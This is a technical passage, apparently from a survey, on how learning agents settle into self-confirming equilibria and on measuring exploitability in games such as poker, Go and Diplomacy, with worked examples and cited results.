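Always charging the low price and always charging the high price are also Berk-Nash equilibria. If the monopolist never charges one of the prices, no data contradict the belief that nothing would sell at that price. Esponda and Pouzo propose two refinements to narrow down the equilibria.

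Exhaustive learning requires that the agent expects no action in any state to change its beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong. A monopolist who is wrongly certain that the product never sells at the high price expects to learn nothing from trying that price, and so meets the requirement.

Exhaustive learning matters because an agent that plans with fixed beliefs can misjudge actions that would change them. In one example, a safe investment pays 2/3 now. Another option costs 1/3 now and lets the agent choose next period between the same safe investment and a risky one. Two models are equally likely, and each predicts that the risky investment pays 3 in one of two states and 0 in the other. The agent always arrives in the state where the true model predicts 0, so arriving reveals which model is true. An agent that updates its beliefs then takes the safe investment, and with a discount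 factor of 0.9 the option is worth −1/3 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.27. A planner that keeps its even odds expects the risky investment to pay 1.5, so it values the option at 1.02 and wrongly prefers it to the safe 0.67.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a learning agent's behaviour settles down, it does so at a Berk-Nash equilibrium, as long as the agent is impatient enough or the steady state has exhaustive learning. If neither condition holds, an agent that anticipates its own learning can settle on an action that no fixed belief would justify.

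The second refinement, perfect Berk-Nash equilibrium, forces the agent to take every action in every state with at least a small probability ε. It keeps only the limits of equilibria with exhaustive learning as ε shrinks to zero. In the two-state example, forced trials eventually include GO, RIGHT, so the reward of 10 enters the data and STOP is no longer an equilibrium. More generally, the refinement leaves only optimal policies if the candidate models include the true one and experiments can reach every state.

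If the candidate models exclude the true one, the refinement can eliminate the best policy. Always charging the low price earns the monopolist 1.33, but it is an equilibrium only because the monopolist falsely believes the high price would not sell. Experiments correct that belief and make the high price look better than it is. The only perfect equilibrium is to charge each price half the time, which earns 1.20.

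### Computing equilibria and distrusting the model

Zhu and Han (2026) give a method for finding these fixed points in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*. They use linear programming to find an optimal policy for each model in a finite list, then check how well every model on the list fits the long-run frequencies of states and actions under that policy in M. A model and its policy form an equilibrium if no other model fits those frequencies better. The search can fail because each model may lead to a policy whose frequencies another model fits better. Zhu and Han's existence theorem assumes a continuous range of models, so it does not cover a finite list.

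A small change in the model can also change the optimal policy abruptly, which makes the search unstable. Zhu and Han add a bonus for randomness, which gives each model a unique policy that changes smoothly with the model. They also propose an online version that treats the choice of model as a bandit problem. It discards implausible models and searches more finely around promising ones. In their numerical tests, the online version converged to the best-fitting model, but the monopolist example shows that such a model can still support a poor policy. The exact calculation requires the transition probabilities of M, so it is mainly useful for predicting where a learner will settle in a known simulator.

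Formenti studies players who know that their models may all be wrong. They evaluate each action cautiously, by considering departures from their models and penalising larger ones. In equilibrium, each player's strategy is best by this criterion, and what the player observes does not contradict the models. Formenti proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of action profiles that can occur in equilibrium. Greater aversion to uncertainty has no such consistent effect unless two conditions hold, one of which is that players observe their own payoffs.

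Caution does not remove the trap in the two-state example. If RIGHT might give a reward of −1, a cautious agent chooses STOP, as a pessimistic planner would, and learns nothing about RIGHT.

### The superposition trap

One trial of GO, RIGHT would expose the error in M-hat. By contrast, *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can try the action it has been avoiding, measure the reward correctly, and still be right to avoid that action until the agent retrains.

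The agent chooses between two branches, S and E. It then sees two of three random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and stores them in a two-dimensional memory. It has to reproduce them, and it loses reward in proportion to the squared error. On S, it sees either the first and third numbers or the second and third. On E, it sees either the first and third or the first and second. Since there are three numbers and only two dimensions, some of the numbers have to overlap in memory, which is known as superposition.

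If the agent always chooses S, the best code stores numbers 1 and 2 in the same place, because S never requires both. This gives perfect results on S. On E, half the episodes contain both numbers, and the memory holds only their sum. The agent reports the sum for each, so each answer is wrong by the other number and the expected squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. Averaged over both kinds of episode, the loss on E is 1. E has a base reward of 0.5 and S a base reward of 0, which gives these returns:

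| Code fitted to | Return from S | Return from E |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | −0.5 |
| E | −1 | 0.5 |

An agent that keeps the first code and tries E really earns −0.5, so switching branches alone doesn't help. Changing the code alone doesn't help either, because the code is already perfect for S. The equilibrium gap for either single change is zero in the true environment, but making both changes gains 0.5. The policy STOP, LEFT has the same structure, except that here one of the two changes is to the agent's memory.

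To test stability, Shi and colleagues let the agent choose E with probability p, refit the code perfectly for each p, and move p towards the branch with the higher return. While p is below about 38%, the best code is the same as the one fitted to S, because errors on E count for too little in the average. By their formula, the tipping point in this example is at about p = 44%. An agent that starts below it ends up always choosing S, with a return of 0, and one that starts above it ends up always choosing E, with a return of 0.5. The average return rises steadily in both cases, from about −0.2 near the tipping point, so the learning curve doesn't show when an agent is heading for the worse policy.

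The trap persists if the agent has to choose E in a fixed share of episodes, as long as that share is below 38%. In related constructions, it also persists when all numbers appear equally often on both branches, or when the agent learns separately how to store the numbers and how to read them out.

Shi and colleagues then trained neural networks on the three-number task with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using 100 runs per condition.

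| Memory dimensions | Initial probability of E | Runs that ended up favouring S | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 96 | −0.251 |
| 2 | 86% | 0 | −0.121 |
| 64 | 9.5% | 0 | −0.026 |
| 64 | 86% | 0 | −0.028 |

With two dimensions, the starting policy largely determined the outcome. With 64, every run ended up favouring E.

Two remedies are to give the agent more memory and to replay enough stored data from the better action while fitting the code. Let Δ be the gap between the best action and the next best when each has its own code, and let e be the smallest number such that a single code can bring every action within e of the best it can do with its own code. If fitting and return estimates are exact, and the best action's share of the training weight always exceeds e/Δ, the agent escapes the trap from any starting policy that sometimes chooses that action.

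In the example, e is 0.4375 and Δ is 0.5, so the condition requires a share of 87.5% for E. This is much more than needed, because E is the better branch at any share above the tipping point of 44%. Replaying equal amounts of S and E is therefore enough if the replayed data have 88% of the total weight. But if this replay continues after the agent switches to E, the code remains a compromise and the return is only about 0.28. Once the agent reliably chooses E, stopping the replay raises the return to 0.5.

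### The policy player and the model player

These traps may seem to contradict an earlier theorem. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the learning loop as a game. The policy player maximises reward in the model, and the model player minimises prediction error on the data that the policy collects. They prove that the policy is near-optimal at equilibrium, with a regret of at most a constant times

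ε_π + √ε_M / (1 − γ)² + D / (1 − γ)

Here ε_π is how far the policy falls short of the best one in the model, and ε_M is the model's prediction error on the policy's own data. D is the total variation distance between the states and actions that an optimal policy visits in M and those it would visit in M-hat.

Only D remains large for STOP, LEFT. Rajeswaran and colleagues assume known rewards, so this example puts the error in a transition instead. RIGHT leads to a room worth 10 in M, but to a room worth −1 in M-hat. STOP, LEFT is optimal in M-hat, so ε_π is 0. M-hat also predicts that policy's episodes perfectly, so ε_M is 0. The optimal policy in M, GO, RIGHT, visits s0, s1 and a room. D is 1/3 because only the room, one of the three visits, differs between M and M-hat.

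More computation can reduce ε_π, and more data can reduce ε_M if the model is flexible enough. Neither reduces D, which depends on states the current policy does not visit. Rajeswaran and colleagues explain that the game can have several equilibria and that D reflects the quality of the one reached. They add that D is unavoidable if the aim is a globally optimal policy. A tester cannot calculate D without knowing an optimal policy. In the monopolist's case, ε_M also stays large, because all four predicted chances of a sale are wrong by 20 percentage points and no model in the class can correct them.

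The paper suggests starting episodes from a wide range of states, which makes the model accurate over more of the state space. It also compares two ways of running the loop. The first refits the model closely to recent data and changes the policy slowly. The second optimises the policy fully and changes the model slowly, using all past data. On a simulated robot arm, the first recovered faster after the arm's dynamics changed. The second recovered faster after the goals changed, because its model was accurate over a wider range of states.

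### Cooperation that each agent's model supports

When several agents learn, an agent's model can also be wrong about how the others would respond to a change in its policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

Meulemans and colleagues consider agents that predict their own actions together with other agents' actions. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. If it predicts that the other agent will always make the same choice, it expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If both agents reason this way, both cooperate, as each predicted. This is a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is optimal given its own model,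 and the model correctly predicts what happens.

The model must also predict what would follow a defection, although it gives defection a probability of zero. The definition therefore takes the limit of a series of models in which both agents cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. In each of these models, a defection by one agent implies a defection by the other, so this remains the prediction as ε goes to zero.

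The multiplayer equilibrium gap measures how much an agent could gain by changing its own policy while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Mutual cooperation has a gap of 2, because an agent that defects alone raises its payoff from 3 to 5. Mutual defection has a gap of zero, because an agent that cooperates alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Ranking the two outcomes by equilibrium gap would therefore favour mutual defection, even though it gives each agent 2 less than mutual cooperation.

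Whether an agent could gain 2 by defecting depends on how the other agent would respond. If the agents are copies that always choose alike, one can't defect alone, and the best possible payoff is 3. If their choices are independent, an agent could gain 2. Their episodes can't show which case holds because neither agent ever defects.

Meulemans and colleagues also show how agents could come to cooperate without knowing in advance that they are copies. Two copies play repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Both may defect at first, but every matching move strengthens their belief that they are copies. If that belief is strong enough at the start, they eventually begin to cooperate and never stop. Otherwise they always defect, which is also an equilibrium of this kind. With the payoffs above, an agent that expects a non-copy to defect should cooperate if it thinks the chance of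 facing a copy is above one in three, since cooperating is then worth more than 1.

### How to detect the problem

Data from the policy's own episodes can't show what untried actions would do, so most of the useful tests change what the agent does or where it starts, and the right test depends on the cause.

| | Force the avoided action | Sort prediction errors by state | Retrain from another policy |
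|---|---|---|---|
| STOP, LEFT | Reveals the reward of 10 | No errors to find | Works if the new policy tries GO, RIGHT |
| Monopolist | Both prices are already in use | Reveals that past sales matter | Returns to the even mixture |
| Superposition trap | Confirms a return of −0.5 | Reveals errors on E, if the data include E | Works from above the tipping point |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Shows whether the other agent also defects | No errors to find | May lead to mutual defection |

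The simplest method is forced exploration, which means taking random actions some of the time. If a program that follows STOP, LEFT picks a random action 10% of the time, it takes GO in 5% of episodes and then RIGHT in 5% of those, or once in 400 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing the reward of 10 requires about 1,200 episodes. A tester who forces GO and then RIGHT needs only one episode. Choosing trials on purpose is therefore better, starting with actions that the model rates poorly but has no data on.

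A tester can also start training episodes in states the policy rarely reaches. If the return rises afterward, the old policy was not the best the agent could learn. Shi and colleagues tried this in a four-stage version of their task, where early errors kept the agent from reaching later stages. Temporarily starting episodes at all four stages raised the final return of agents with two-dimensional memories from 0.47 to 1.23, and the gain remained after normal training resumed. The return of agents with 64-dimensional memories hardly changed. In MiniGrid DoorKey, where the agent must find a key and open a door, a similar intervention raised success rates in 11 of 12 comparisons.

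The same precaution applies when the equations of the environment are known exactly. *Equilibrium World Models* (Schaab and Scheidegger, 2026) studies neural networks that solve economic models. The usual training method checks the equations only in states that the current solution visits, so a solution can be accurate there and wrong after a rare disaster. Schaab and Scheidegger add rare and hypothetical states to the training and test on states held out from it. In a small growth model, the added training states cut errors in the disaster region by about a factor of ten. In a larger model of international business cycles, their method reached a verified solution from nearly all starting points, while the usual method reached none.

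When two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, a tester can override one copy's choice and make it defect. If the other still cooperates, anyone who can override one copy alone can gain 2. The test doesn't show whether the other copy would also defect if the first chose to defect for its own reasons.

A program that fits its model only to recent episodes can lose accuracy on actions it has stopped taking. Shi and colleagues tested a remedy on DreamerV3, an agent that plans with a learned model, in the survival game Crafter. They split a quarter of the model's training weight equally between stages of progress, so that rare advanced stages counted for more. The average training score rose from 7.83 to 8.43, and scores improved in all three pairs of runs. Rebalancing stored data also helped one agent on two simulated robot tasks, but it lowered another agent's return on one of them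 from 39.9 to 28.8. Shi and colleagues note that the gains on public tasks do not show that superposition caused the original problem. Old data can't help with an action that the agent has never tried.

**Different starting policies.** A developer can repeat the training process from several starting policies and compare the results in the true environment. If one run gets a higher return than the others, the difference is a lower bound on the others' regret. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the starting policies may lead to the same trap. In the superposition example, five starting probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would all fall below the tipping point only about 1.6% of the time. But if all five favoured S, as small variations on the current policy would, they could all end with a return of 0. At least one run should therefore start with a policy that strongly favours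 the action the current policy avoids, and that run should also retrain the model and any learned memory.

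## Measuring exploitability when there are other players

In a game, how well a policy does depends on the other players, so there may be no policy that is best against every opponent. Always playing rock beats an opponent who always plays scissors and loses to one who always plays paper. Game theorists therefore judge strategies (players' policies) by the equilibrium gap. This gap also measures how far the strategies fall short of the best available guarantee, but only in two-player zero-sum games, where one player wins what the other loses.

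### Why the gap works in zero-sum games

Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value v*, the highest average payoff that the first player can guarantee against any opponent. The exploitability of a strategy π₁ is its shortfall from that guarantee:

exploitability(π₁) = v* − (payoff of π₁ against its worst-case opponent)

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v* is 0. Always playing rock loses every game to paper, so its exploitability is 1. Playing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 0.25 per game to paper, so its exploitability is 0.25. Choosing uniformly at random has an exploitability of 0. All three strategies average 0 against an optimal player, who also chooses uniformly at random, so their average scores against that player can't be used to rank them.

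In a large game nobody knows v*, but it cancels out when a tester judges a pair of strategies together. Let b₁(π₂) be the most the first player can earn against π₂, and b₂(π₁) the most the second can earn against π₁. The two exploitabilities are then v* + b₂(π₁) and b₁(π₂) − v*, which add up to

b₁(π₂) + b₂(π₁)

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls this sum NashConv. You can compute it without solving the game by finding two best responses, the strategies that earn the most against π₁ and against π₂. NashConv also equals the sum of the two players' equilibrium gaps, because their current payoffs add up to zero.

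The two measures agree only when summed over both players. If the first player always plays rock and the second chooses at random, the first player gains nothing by changing, but the second gains 1 by switching to paper. A tester who computed only the first player's gap would miss the flaw in that player's strategy, because it appears in the second player's gap.

Published figures also use different scales. In two-player Texas hold'em, each hand starts with two forced bets, the big blind and a small blind of half that size. A player who always folds loses one big blind per hand in one seat and half a big blind in the other. The strategy's NashConv is the sum of these losses, 1.5 big blinds, while its exploitability is usually their average, 0.75.

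### A zero gap with a poor outcome

Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each gets 1 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. When both play A, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so the gap is zero even though each player could earn 9 more. As with the policy STOP, LEFT in the two-state example, improving requires two changes at once, but here each player must make one of them.

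The game has a third equilibrium that is even worse. If each player chooses A with probability 10/11, the other averages about 0.91 from either action and has no reason to change. If each player instead chooses B 90% of the time, both average 8.11, but either could raise this to 9 by always choosing B. Ranking by equilibrium gap would therefore put the equilibria that average 0.91 and 1 ahead of the policies that average 8.11.

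In a zero-sum game, players can also combine strategies from different equilibria without losing anything. But in this game, a player trained for the equilibrium at A gets 0 when paired with one trained for the equilibrium at B.

Diplomacy, a seven-player board game about alliances, shows the problem on a larger scale. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained agents for a version without negotiation and measured exploitability by having a search program play against six copies of an agent. They warn that agents can have low measured exploitability without being strong. For example, if all the agents play moves fixed in advance and unite to defeat anyone who deviates, a player gains nothing by deviating, however bad the fixed moves are.

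The measurement also depended heavily on the search. Seven equal players would each win a seventh of the points, or about 14%. Against one trained agent, a weak exploiter that saw a single sample of its opponents' moves exceeded that share by less than 1 percentage point. The strongest exploiter exceeded that share by 34 percentage points, winning about 48% of the points.

Diplomacy programs have since become much stronger. In 2022 a team at Meta reported that its program Cicero had reached human level in the full game with negotiation. The team based this on Cicero's scores against people in an online league, which test strength in a game like this more directly than exploitability does.

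### Three ways to find a best response

When one player's strategy in a two-player game is fixed, the other player faces a single-agent decision process, and the best response is the optimal policy for that process. Measuring exploitability therefore requires finding the opponent's optimal policy, which is the same kind of problem that makes regret hard to compute.

In a small game, a tester can calculate exploitability exactly by working backwards through every possible sequence of moves. If players have hidden cards, the responder has to choose one action for each information set, a group of positions that look the same to it. The tester works out how likely each position in the group is under the fixed strategy, then picks the action with the highest average payoff. Letting the responder see the hidden cards would make the calculation easier but overstate exploitability, giving an upper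 bound for the same reason that a planner who sees the future gives an upper bound on V*.

This calculation is barely feasible for limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for no-limit hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points.

**Local best response.** Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a shortcut for no-limit poker. The exploiter can query the tested program's strategy for any hand, and it plays as follows:

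1. Start by treating every private hand the opponent could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the opponent, multiply the probability of each hand by the chance that the strategy takes that action with it. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. For each possible bet, work out how often the opponent would fold and how often the exploiter would win otherwise, assuming that neither player bets again.
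4. Take the action with the highest expected gain, or fold if none has a positive one.

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the exploiter would win 60% of the time if it checked, so checking is worth 6 chips. If it bets 10, the opponent folds 40% of the time, and the exploiter wins half the hands in which the opponent calls. Betting is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10) = 7 chips, so the exploiter bets.

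Timbers and colleagues train an exploiter with reinforcement learning instead of using poker-specific rules. The exploiter searches ahead using a neural network, and it samples the opponent's hidden cards from the correct probabilities given the opponent's fixed strategy. It can learn to play against any program whose strategy it can query.

An exploiter is a legal strategy whichever method produces it, so it can't win more on average than the best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error. If the exploiter fails to win, the tester learns almost nothing, because a better one may exist. Timbers and colleagues compared the two approximate methods on simple strategies in a reduced form of hold'em, where they knew the exact answer. The figures are NashConv in big blinds.

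| Strategy | Exact | Found by local best response | Found by trained exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| Act at random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

Each method misses about a third of the exploitability in one case where the other measures it almost exactly. A tester should therefore run several exploiters, choose the one with the largest result, and report its result on fresh games, so that a lucky run doesn't inflate the figure.

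Even an imperfect exploiter can reveal more about a policy's weaknesses than a match against a strong opponent. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning method to train an agent for Leduc poker, which has a six-card deck. The agent lost only 0.72 per game to a near-optimal program, but its exact NashConv was 4.78, or 2.39 per seat, slightly worse than that of random play. The trained exploiter found 93% of the agent's exact NashConv.

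### Poker programs that did worse than folding

In 2016 the best no-limit poker programs all planned in a simplified game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. The top three programs in that year's main competition were separated by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested the second and third, Slumbot and Act1, together with two earlier programs from the University of Alberta. All four lost more than 3 big blinds per hand to local best response, at least four times what they would have lost by always folding.

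The table gives some of the results in big blinds per hand. "Full Cards" was another program that distinguished every hand but planned with only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot and bet everything.

| What the exploiter could do | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 0.52 | 0.41 | −0.42 |
| The four actions, in the last two rounds | 4.02 | 2.60 | −0.54 |
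| 56 bet sizes, in all rounds | 0.76 | 2.43 | 1.61 |
| 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds | 3.76 | 3.30 | 2.40 |

The result for Slumbot ranges from 0.52 to 4.02 depending on the exploiter. Giving the exploiter more choices did not always help, because it is greedy. When it could bet from the start, it often made large bets before the opponent's actions had revealed much.

Full Cards shows how misleading a failed search can be. The exploiter lost 0.54 per hand when limited to the program's own four actions, although an exact best response limited to those actions wins 0.09. With more bet sizes, the exploiter won 2.40, because the program responded poorly to bets missing from its simplified game.

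These results no longer describe the best poker programs. DeepStack, which replans at every decision from the actual hand and bets, was the first program to beat professional players at no-limit hold'em. Schmid (2021) reports in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that it won 0.49 big blinds per hand over 44,852 games against 33 professionals. Local best response lost to it in all four configurations, by 0.38 to 0.78 big blinds per hand. Two of those configurations included the 56 bet sizes, which makes this stronger evidence than the early tests of Full Cards. DeepStack's exact exploitability is still unknown because the game is too large to compute it.

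Grouping hands is still useful, although Schmid calls the older approach of solving one simplified game in advance "mostly obsolete". Kim and Sandholm (2026) note in *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* that Libratus and Pluribus, two programs that beat top professionals after DeepStack, both relied on grouping.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In games without hidden information, such as chess and Go, exploitability can fail to distinguish strong programs from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also reporting how much training an exploiter needs. To test their own exploiter, they trained a version of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, and the exploiter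 learned to beat it.

The best-known attack came later, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), which trained an exploiter against KataGo, a leading Go program. The exploiter won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, by getting it to make serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer. KataGo's record of beating nearly everyone in ordinary play had not revealed the weakness.

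*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. After fixing a weakness, a developer should therefore train a new exploiter from scratch, because the old one will test only the old weakness.

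### When a more detailed model gives a worse strategy

Planning in a simplified game, called an abstraction, is a form of planning in an estimated model. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* that a finer abstraction can give a worse strategy than a coarser one, even though it leaves out less of the game.

The experiments used Leduc poker, whose deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings, because it is small enough to solve exactly. An equilibrium was computed for each simplified game, and the first player's strategy was then measured for exploitability in the real game. Exploitability is given in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

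| | Opponent in the model sees everything | Opponent in the model confuses jacks and queens |
|---|---|---|
| First player confuses jacks and queens | 69.0 | 272.2 |
| First player sees everything | 0 | 348.9 |

Giving the first player more information removes all exploitability in the left column but makes the strategy 28% more exploitable in the right column. In the right column, the planner looks for the best strategy against an opponent who can't tell a jack from a queen. More information gives the first player more ways to take advantage of that weakness, which the real opponent doesn't have.

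The cause is easier to see in a smaller game, where the first player can choose SAFE, which always pays 0, or RISKY, which pays 1 if the opponent replies x and −5 if the opponent replies y. The planner's model leaves out y. If it also leaves out RISKY, the planner chooses SAFE, which has an exploitability of 0. If a finer model adds RISKY but still leaves out y, RISKY appears to be worth 1, so the planner chooses it and can lose 5 in the real game.

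Waugh and colleagues prove that refining the first player's view can't increase exploitability if the model leaves the opponent's options and information complete. The planner then maximises the true worst-case payoff over a larger set of strategies. But a model with a complete opponent is usually too large to solve. The bound of twice the model's value error still applies to simplified games, but the error must include the strategy's value against replies the model omits.

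Planning during play can go wrong in a similar way even when the rules are exact. Schmid gives the example of rock-paper-scissors where the first player moves secretly and the second player then plans a reply. If the planner assumes the first player will stick to the equilibrium strategy of moving uniformly at random, every reply earns 0, so "always rock" has a gap of zero in the planner's problem. But the first player can respond by always choosing paper, so the strategy's exploitability in the full game is 1. DeepStack avoids this by also requiring that, whatever hand the opponent holds, its new plan give them no more than the plan it replaces.

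### Planning in a learned game

*Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) presents LAMIR, a method that learns its simplified game from experience. During training, LAMIR needs a simulator that produces complete games, including what each player saw. From these games it learns to predict the next situation, the rewards and the legal actions. It also sorts the information sets possible at each point into a limited number of groups. When it plays, it looks ahead in the learned game and no longer needs the simulator.

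The look-ahead has to cover hands the player doesn't hold. If a poker player with two kings considered only positions in which they have two kings, they would be planning against an opponent who knows about the kings. LAMIR therefore plans for every group that is consistent with what both players know.

Kubíček and Lisý measured exploitability in the original game, so errors in the learned model count against the strategy. LAMIR's starting strategy comes from RNaD, a method that had earlier produced an expert-level program for the board game Stratego. In small versions of two bidding games, Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo, LAMIR was less exploitable than RNaD as long as it had enough groups of information sets. Even with a separate group for every information set in the smaller Goofspiel game, LAMIR's exploitability did not reach zero, mainly because of errors in the predicted rewards.

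Exploitability cannot be calculated exactly in larger games, so the paper reports win rates against RNaD instead. The two columns use different rules for grouping information sets.

| Goofspiel with | Grouped by legal actions | Grouped by learned strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cards | 54% | 62% |
| 13 cards | 61% | 58% |
| 15 cards | 80% | 62% |

These results show that planning in the learned game helps against RNaD, but not that the strategies are hard to exploit. The Leduc poker agent that narrowly lost a match was more exploitable than random play. LAMIR also doesn't model chance events such as card deals. Its groups can make a player "forget" earlier information, which in many games removes the guarantee that the planning algorithm reaches an equilibrium.

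Li and Huang (2026), in *Abstraction Agent*, look for a way to group hands without expert knowledge of the game. They give a language model the rules and ask it to propose strategic features, such as how easily a later card could beat a hand. The model scores every hand on these features, and a standard clustering method forms the groups. They compare these groups with a baseline that groups hands by their average chance of winning. The tests use two poker endgames with one card to come, which are small enough to compute an exact best response in the full endgame.

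With 20 groups, the new strategies were 28% more exploitable than the baseline. With 50 groups they were 22% less exploitable, and with 100 groups 62% less. These results are for groups made by GPT-5.5. With two smaller language models, the strategies were more exploitable than the baseline at both 50 and 100 groups. A method that also uses poker-specific calculations of how a hand's strength might change still did better than GPT-5.5's groups. On one endgame with 50 groups, its exploitability was 0.5% of the pot, compared with 1.4% for the language model's groups and 1.9% for the baseline.

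To check that the language model was not just recalling poker advice, Li and Huang invented a betting game about rovers on different kinds of terrain. GPT-5.5 was given only the rules and produced groups from them. Compared with ranking the rovers by expected distance, its groups reduced exploitability by 8% when there were five groups and by 34% when there were 30.

Kim and Sandholm treat actions as words and group them with techniques that place words with similar uses close together. In their tests, finer groupings usually lowered exploitability, so the pathology that Waugh and colleagues found is not typical. But adding groups did not help when they assigned cards to groups at random in a 256-card version of Kuhn poker. Standard poker-specific groupings did better than their method. Since more detail usually helps but sometimes hurts, a developer should measure exploitability after each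 refinement, in the real game if possible.

### What a log of games has to contain

Learning from a log alone requires broader data in a game than in a problem with one decision-maker. With one decision-maker, good data on an optimal policy are enough for a pessimistic planner. *When are Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) proves that in two-player zero-sum games, the log must cover both the equilibrium and what happens when either player deviates from it alone, a condition called unilateral coverage.

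In this example of a zero-sum game, the first player chooses A or B, the second chooses C or D, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The table shows the first player's payoff.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | not in the log |

The pair A, C is an equilibrium because either player would lose 0.5 by switching alone, the first to B or the second to D. The missing entry doesn't matter, since both players would have to switch to reach it. If the log contained only A, C, the payoff for B against C could be 1, and the first player might gain a lot by switching.

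With two players and ten actions each, checking whether a pair of actions is an equilibrium requires 19 of the 100 payoff entries, one for the pair itself and nine for each player's alternatives. With seven players, checking one combination of actions requires 64 of ten million entries. Unilateral coverage therefore requires far fewer entries than full coverage, but which entries it requires depends on the target equilibrium.

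The condition is therefore circular as a practical test, because checking whether a log covers all the deviations from an equilibrium requires knowing the equilibrium, which is what the log is used to learn. The optimal-policy coverage ratio C* has the same problem.

A learner can get around this by minimising an upper bound on the gap. For each player i, let U_i and L_i be upper and lower confidence bounds on the payoff from a set of strategies π. Then

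total gap of π ≤ sum over players of [the largest U_i(φ(π)) over player i's deviations φ − L_i(π)]

The learner chooses the π with the smallest right-hand side. That value can't exceed the bound for a true equilibrium, which has zero gap, so its bound reflects only uncertainty about the equilibrium and unilateral deviations from it. The method therefore succeeds when the data have unilateral coverage, but the learner doesn't have to verify this because the computed bound applies to the strategies it actually chose.

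In the example, the bound for A, C is 0. For B, C it is 1, because the first player gains 0.5 by switching to A, and the second might gain another 0.5 if the missing payoff were −1. The learner therefore picks A, C. If the entry for A, D were missing too, the bound for A, C would rise to 1, and the learner could request a trial of A, D. In large games, minimising the bound can itself be computationally hard.

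When players' interests overlap, a small bound still doesn't measure how good the outcome is. In the coordination game paying 1 or 10, a log with A, A and both mismatches covers every unilateral deviation from A, A. This is enough to certify a gap of zero for A, A, even though the log doesn't include the outcome that pays 10.

### Imitating experts without learning their threats

Experts who follow an equilibrium rarely demonstrate deviations, so a learner can match them in every state that occurs and still leave a large gap, as in the two-player example from Tang and colleagues.

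Suppose two experts play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3 each if both cooperate, 5 for a player who defects alone). Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. The demonstrations contain only cooperation and never show this retaliation, so an imitator might learn to always cooperate. Two such imitators earn 30 each, the same as the experts. But a player who defects in every round against an imitator earns 50, a gain of 20. Against an expert, the best deviation is to defect only in the last round, which gains 2. The gap is small because an expert would retaliate against any earlier defection.

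Tang and colleagues separate the value gap, the difference in payoff between learner and expert, from the regret gap, the difference in how much a player could gain by deviating. Ordinary imitation methods can close the value gap, but to control the regret gap, Tang and colleagues need either demonstrations that reach every state or an expert who will answer questions about states the learner chooses.

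*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the learner can't query the expert, its results must depend partly on how well the demonstrations cover deviations. The paper also gives two methods that query the expert. To reach a gap of ε, the first needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ queries and a program that can compute best responses. The second doesn't need that program but takes on the order of 1/ε⁸ queries. By these bounds, halving the gap takes 16 times as many queries with the first method and 256 times as many with the second.

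A developer with a simulator can at least measure the problem before using an imitator. They can hold the learned policies of all players but one fixed, train that player to maximize its payoff, and compare this payoff with what it earned under its learned policy. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an exploiter that learned to defect in every round would gain the full 20, while comparing the imitators' payoffs with the experts' would show no difference.
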